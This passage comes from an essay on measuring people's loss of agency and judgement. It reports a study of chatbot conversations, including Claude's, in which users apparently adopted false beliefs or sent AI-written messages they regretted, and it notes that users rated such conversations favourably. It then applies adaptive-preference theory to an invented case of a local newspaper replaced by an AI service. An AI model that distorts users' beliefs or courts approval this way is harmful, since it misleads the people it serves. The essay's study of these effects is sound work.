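Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

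These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The true number of people harmed could be higher, because many who regret a message never tell the chatbot, and a single conversation doesn't show what happened next. It could also be lower, because the study has no comparison with life without AI, and some of the harm might have happened anyway. Friends also write each other's break-up messages and call each other's former partners narcissists. The ratings are also approximate. The AI model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels.

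The definition also leaves out most of gradual disempowerment. A citizen who understands politics perfectly, judges it by her own values and votes accordingly is fully empowered by this definition, even if the government ignores every vote. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent and structural. They also don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. So their rates can't serve as a general measure of lost influence, although they could serve as a warning of one way people lose it. Using them this way would require repeating the study regularly and including other companies' chatbots.

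Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different users had started to leave ratings.

### When people stop missing what they lost

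In the same ratings, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when people noticed that something had gone wrong, for example after sending a message they regretted. If a company had asked these users how much money they would accept for the loss of their judgement, many would have said they hadn't lost anything.

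People who have lived without a good for long enough may stop wanting it. Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences, and Jon Elster illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Once people have adapted, every method that relies on their judgement gives a low figure for the loss. They ask for no compensation, their life satisfaction recovers, and the good's price in the wealth accounts drops towards zero. An indicator that measures the good in its own units would still show that it had gone, but not whether its absence mattered.

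People don't adapt to everything. The unemployed German men were no happier in their second year without work than in their first. But they lived among people with jobs, and their children might have felt differently in a society where hardly anyone worked.

Asking people before a loss avoids the problem of adaptation, but they may overestimate how long the loss will make them unhappy. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that young academics expected to be unhappy for years if they failed to get a permanent post, yet those who had failed were about as happy as those who had succeeded. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may be making the same mistake. Estimates of how much a loss matters may therefore be too high if people are asked beforehand and too low if they are asked long afterwards.

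People who have lived both with and without something can best judge how much its loss matters. Researchers could restore something people had lost to a randomly chosen group for six months, then ask how much money they would accept to lose it again. If people who had stopped missing their evening classes refused to give them up a second time, their earlier indifference would suggest that they had adapted to the loss. If they didn't mind losing them again, they had probably stopped valuing the classes. This method works for a class or a job but not for a dead language, and even people who have experienced both conditions may simply prefer what they are used to.

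It also helps to ask how people adapted, because two people may report the same satisfaction when only one has found a substitute for what she lost. Someone who loses her colleagues and finds company in a walking group has, in Goodin's terms, replaced the means and kept her end. If she instead decides that she never needed company, she has changed her ends. Such a change isn't always harmful, though, as when families stopped wanting their daughters' feet bound.

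### Classifying one loss

No single method is good enough, but the methods can be combined. Suppose the weekly newspaper in a town of 20,000 people is about to close because residents now get their news from an AI service. The figures here are invented.

1. Separate the losses. Residents lose sports results and planning notices, which the AI service provides faster. The reporters lose their jobs. The town also loses an independent person who watches the council, and this is the loss to classify.

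2. Find out what the good does, including things people might not notice. The economists Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that American local governments paid more to borrow after their newspapers closed, probably because lenders could no longer rely on anyone to watch them. In this town, 20 of the paper's stories changed a council decision in the past five years. Fourteen began with public documents, and six with a tip from someone who trusted a reporter.

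3. Test the substitute before asking about money. The town runs the AI service alongside the paper for a year. It finds nearly all the problems that appear in documents, but almost none of those that depend on a tip. It can therefore do about two thirds of the job. A cheque to each resident does none of it.

4. Ask for a price in both directions, for losses of several sizes, in a vote that counts. The typical household would pay $40 a year to keep the reporting and would accept $60 to lose it. The sums are so small compared with income that poor substitution can't explain the gap, and they don't show that the good is replaceable either. About 15% refuse any payment. When asked why, most say that the council would be paying them to look away, so their objection is to the offer and the payer.

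5. Work out whether anyone could rebuild it. A new reporter might need five years to earn people's trust. As long as other towns still have newspapers where reporters can train, that is well within the twenty-year limit.

6. Choose an indicator and a floor. The town could require at least one paid reporter, independent of both the council and the AI company, at every council meeting that approves spending.

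7. Ask again after five years, and include people who have moved from towns that kept their newspapers. Residents who have never had a reporter may not know what to miss.

Based on these answers, the loss is serious but not critical. Money can prevent it if spent on reporting rather than on compensating residents. If 8,000 households each paid the $40, they would raise $320,000 a year, enough for three or four reporters.

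The fifth step gives a different result if every town loses its newspaper in the same decade. Nobody would be left to train new reporters, sources would have no one to trust, and a town that wanted its newspaper back couldn't hire reporters from the next town. Scrutiny of local government might then count as a critical stock for the country, although it isn't one for any single town.
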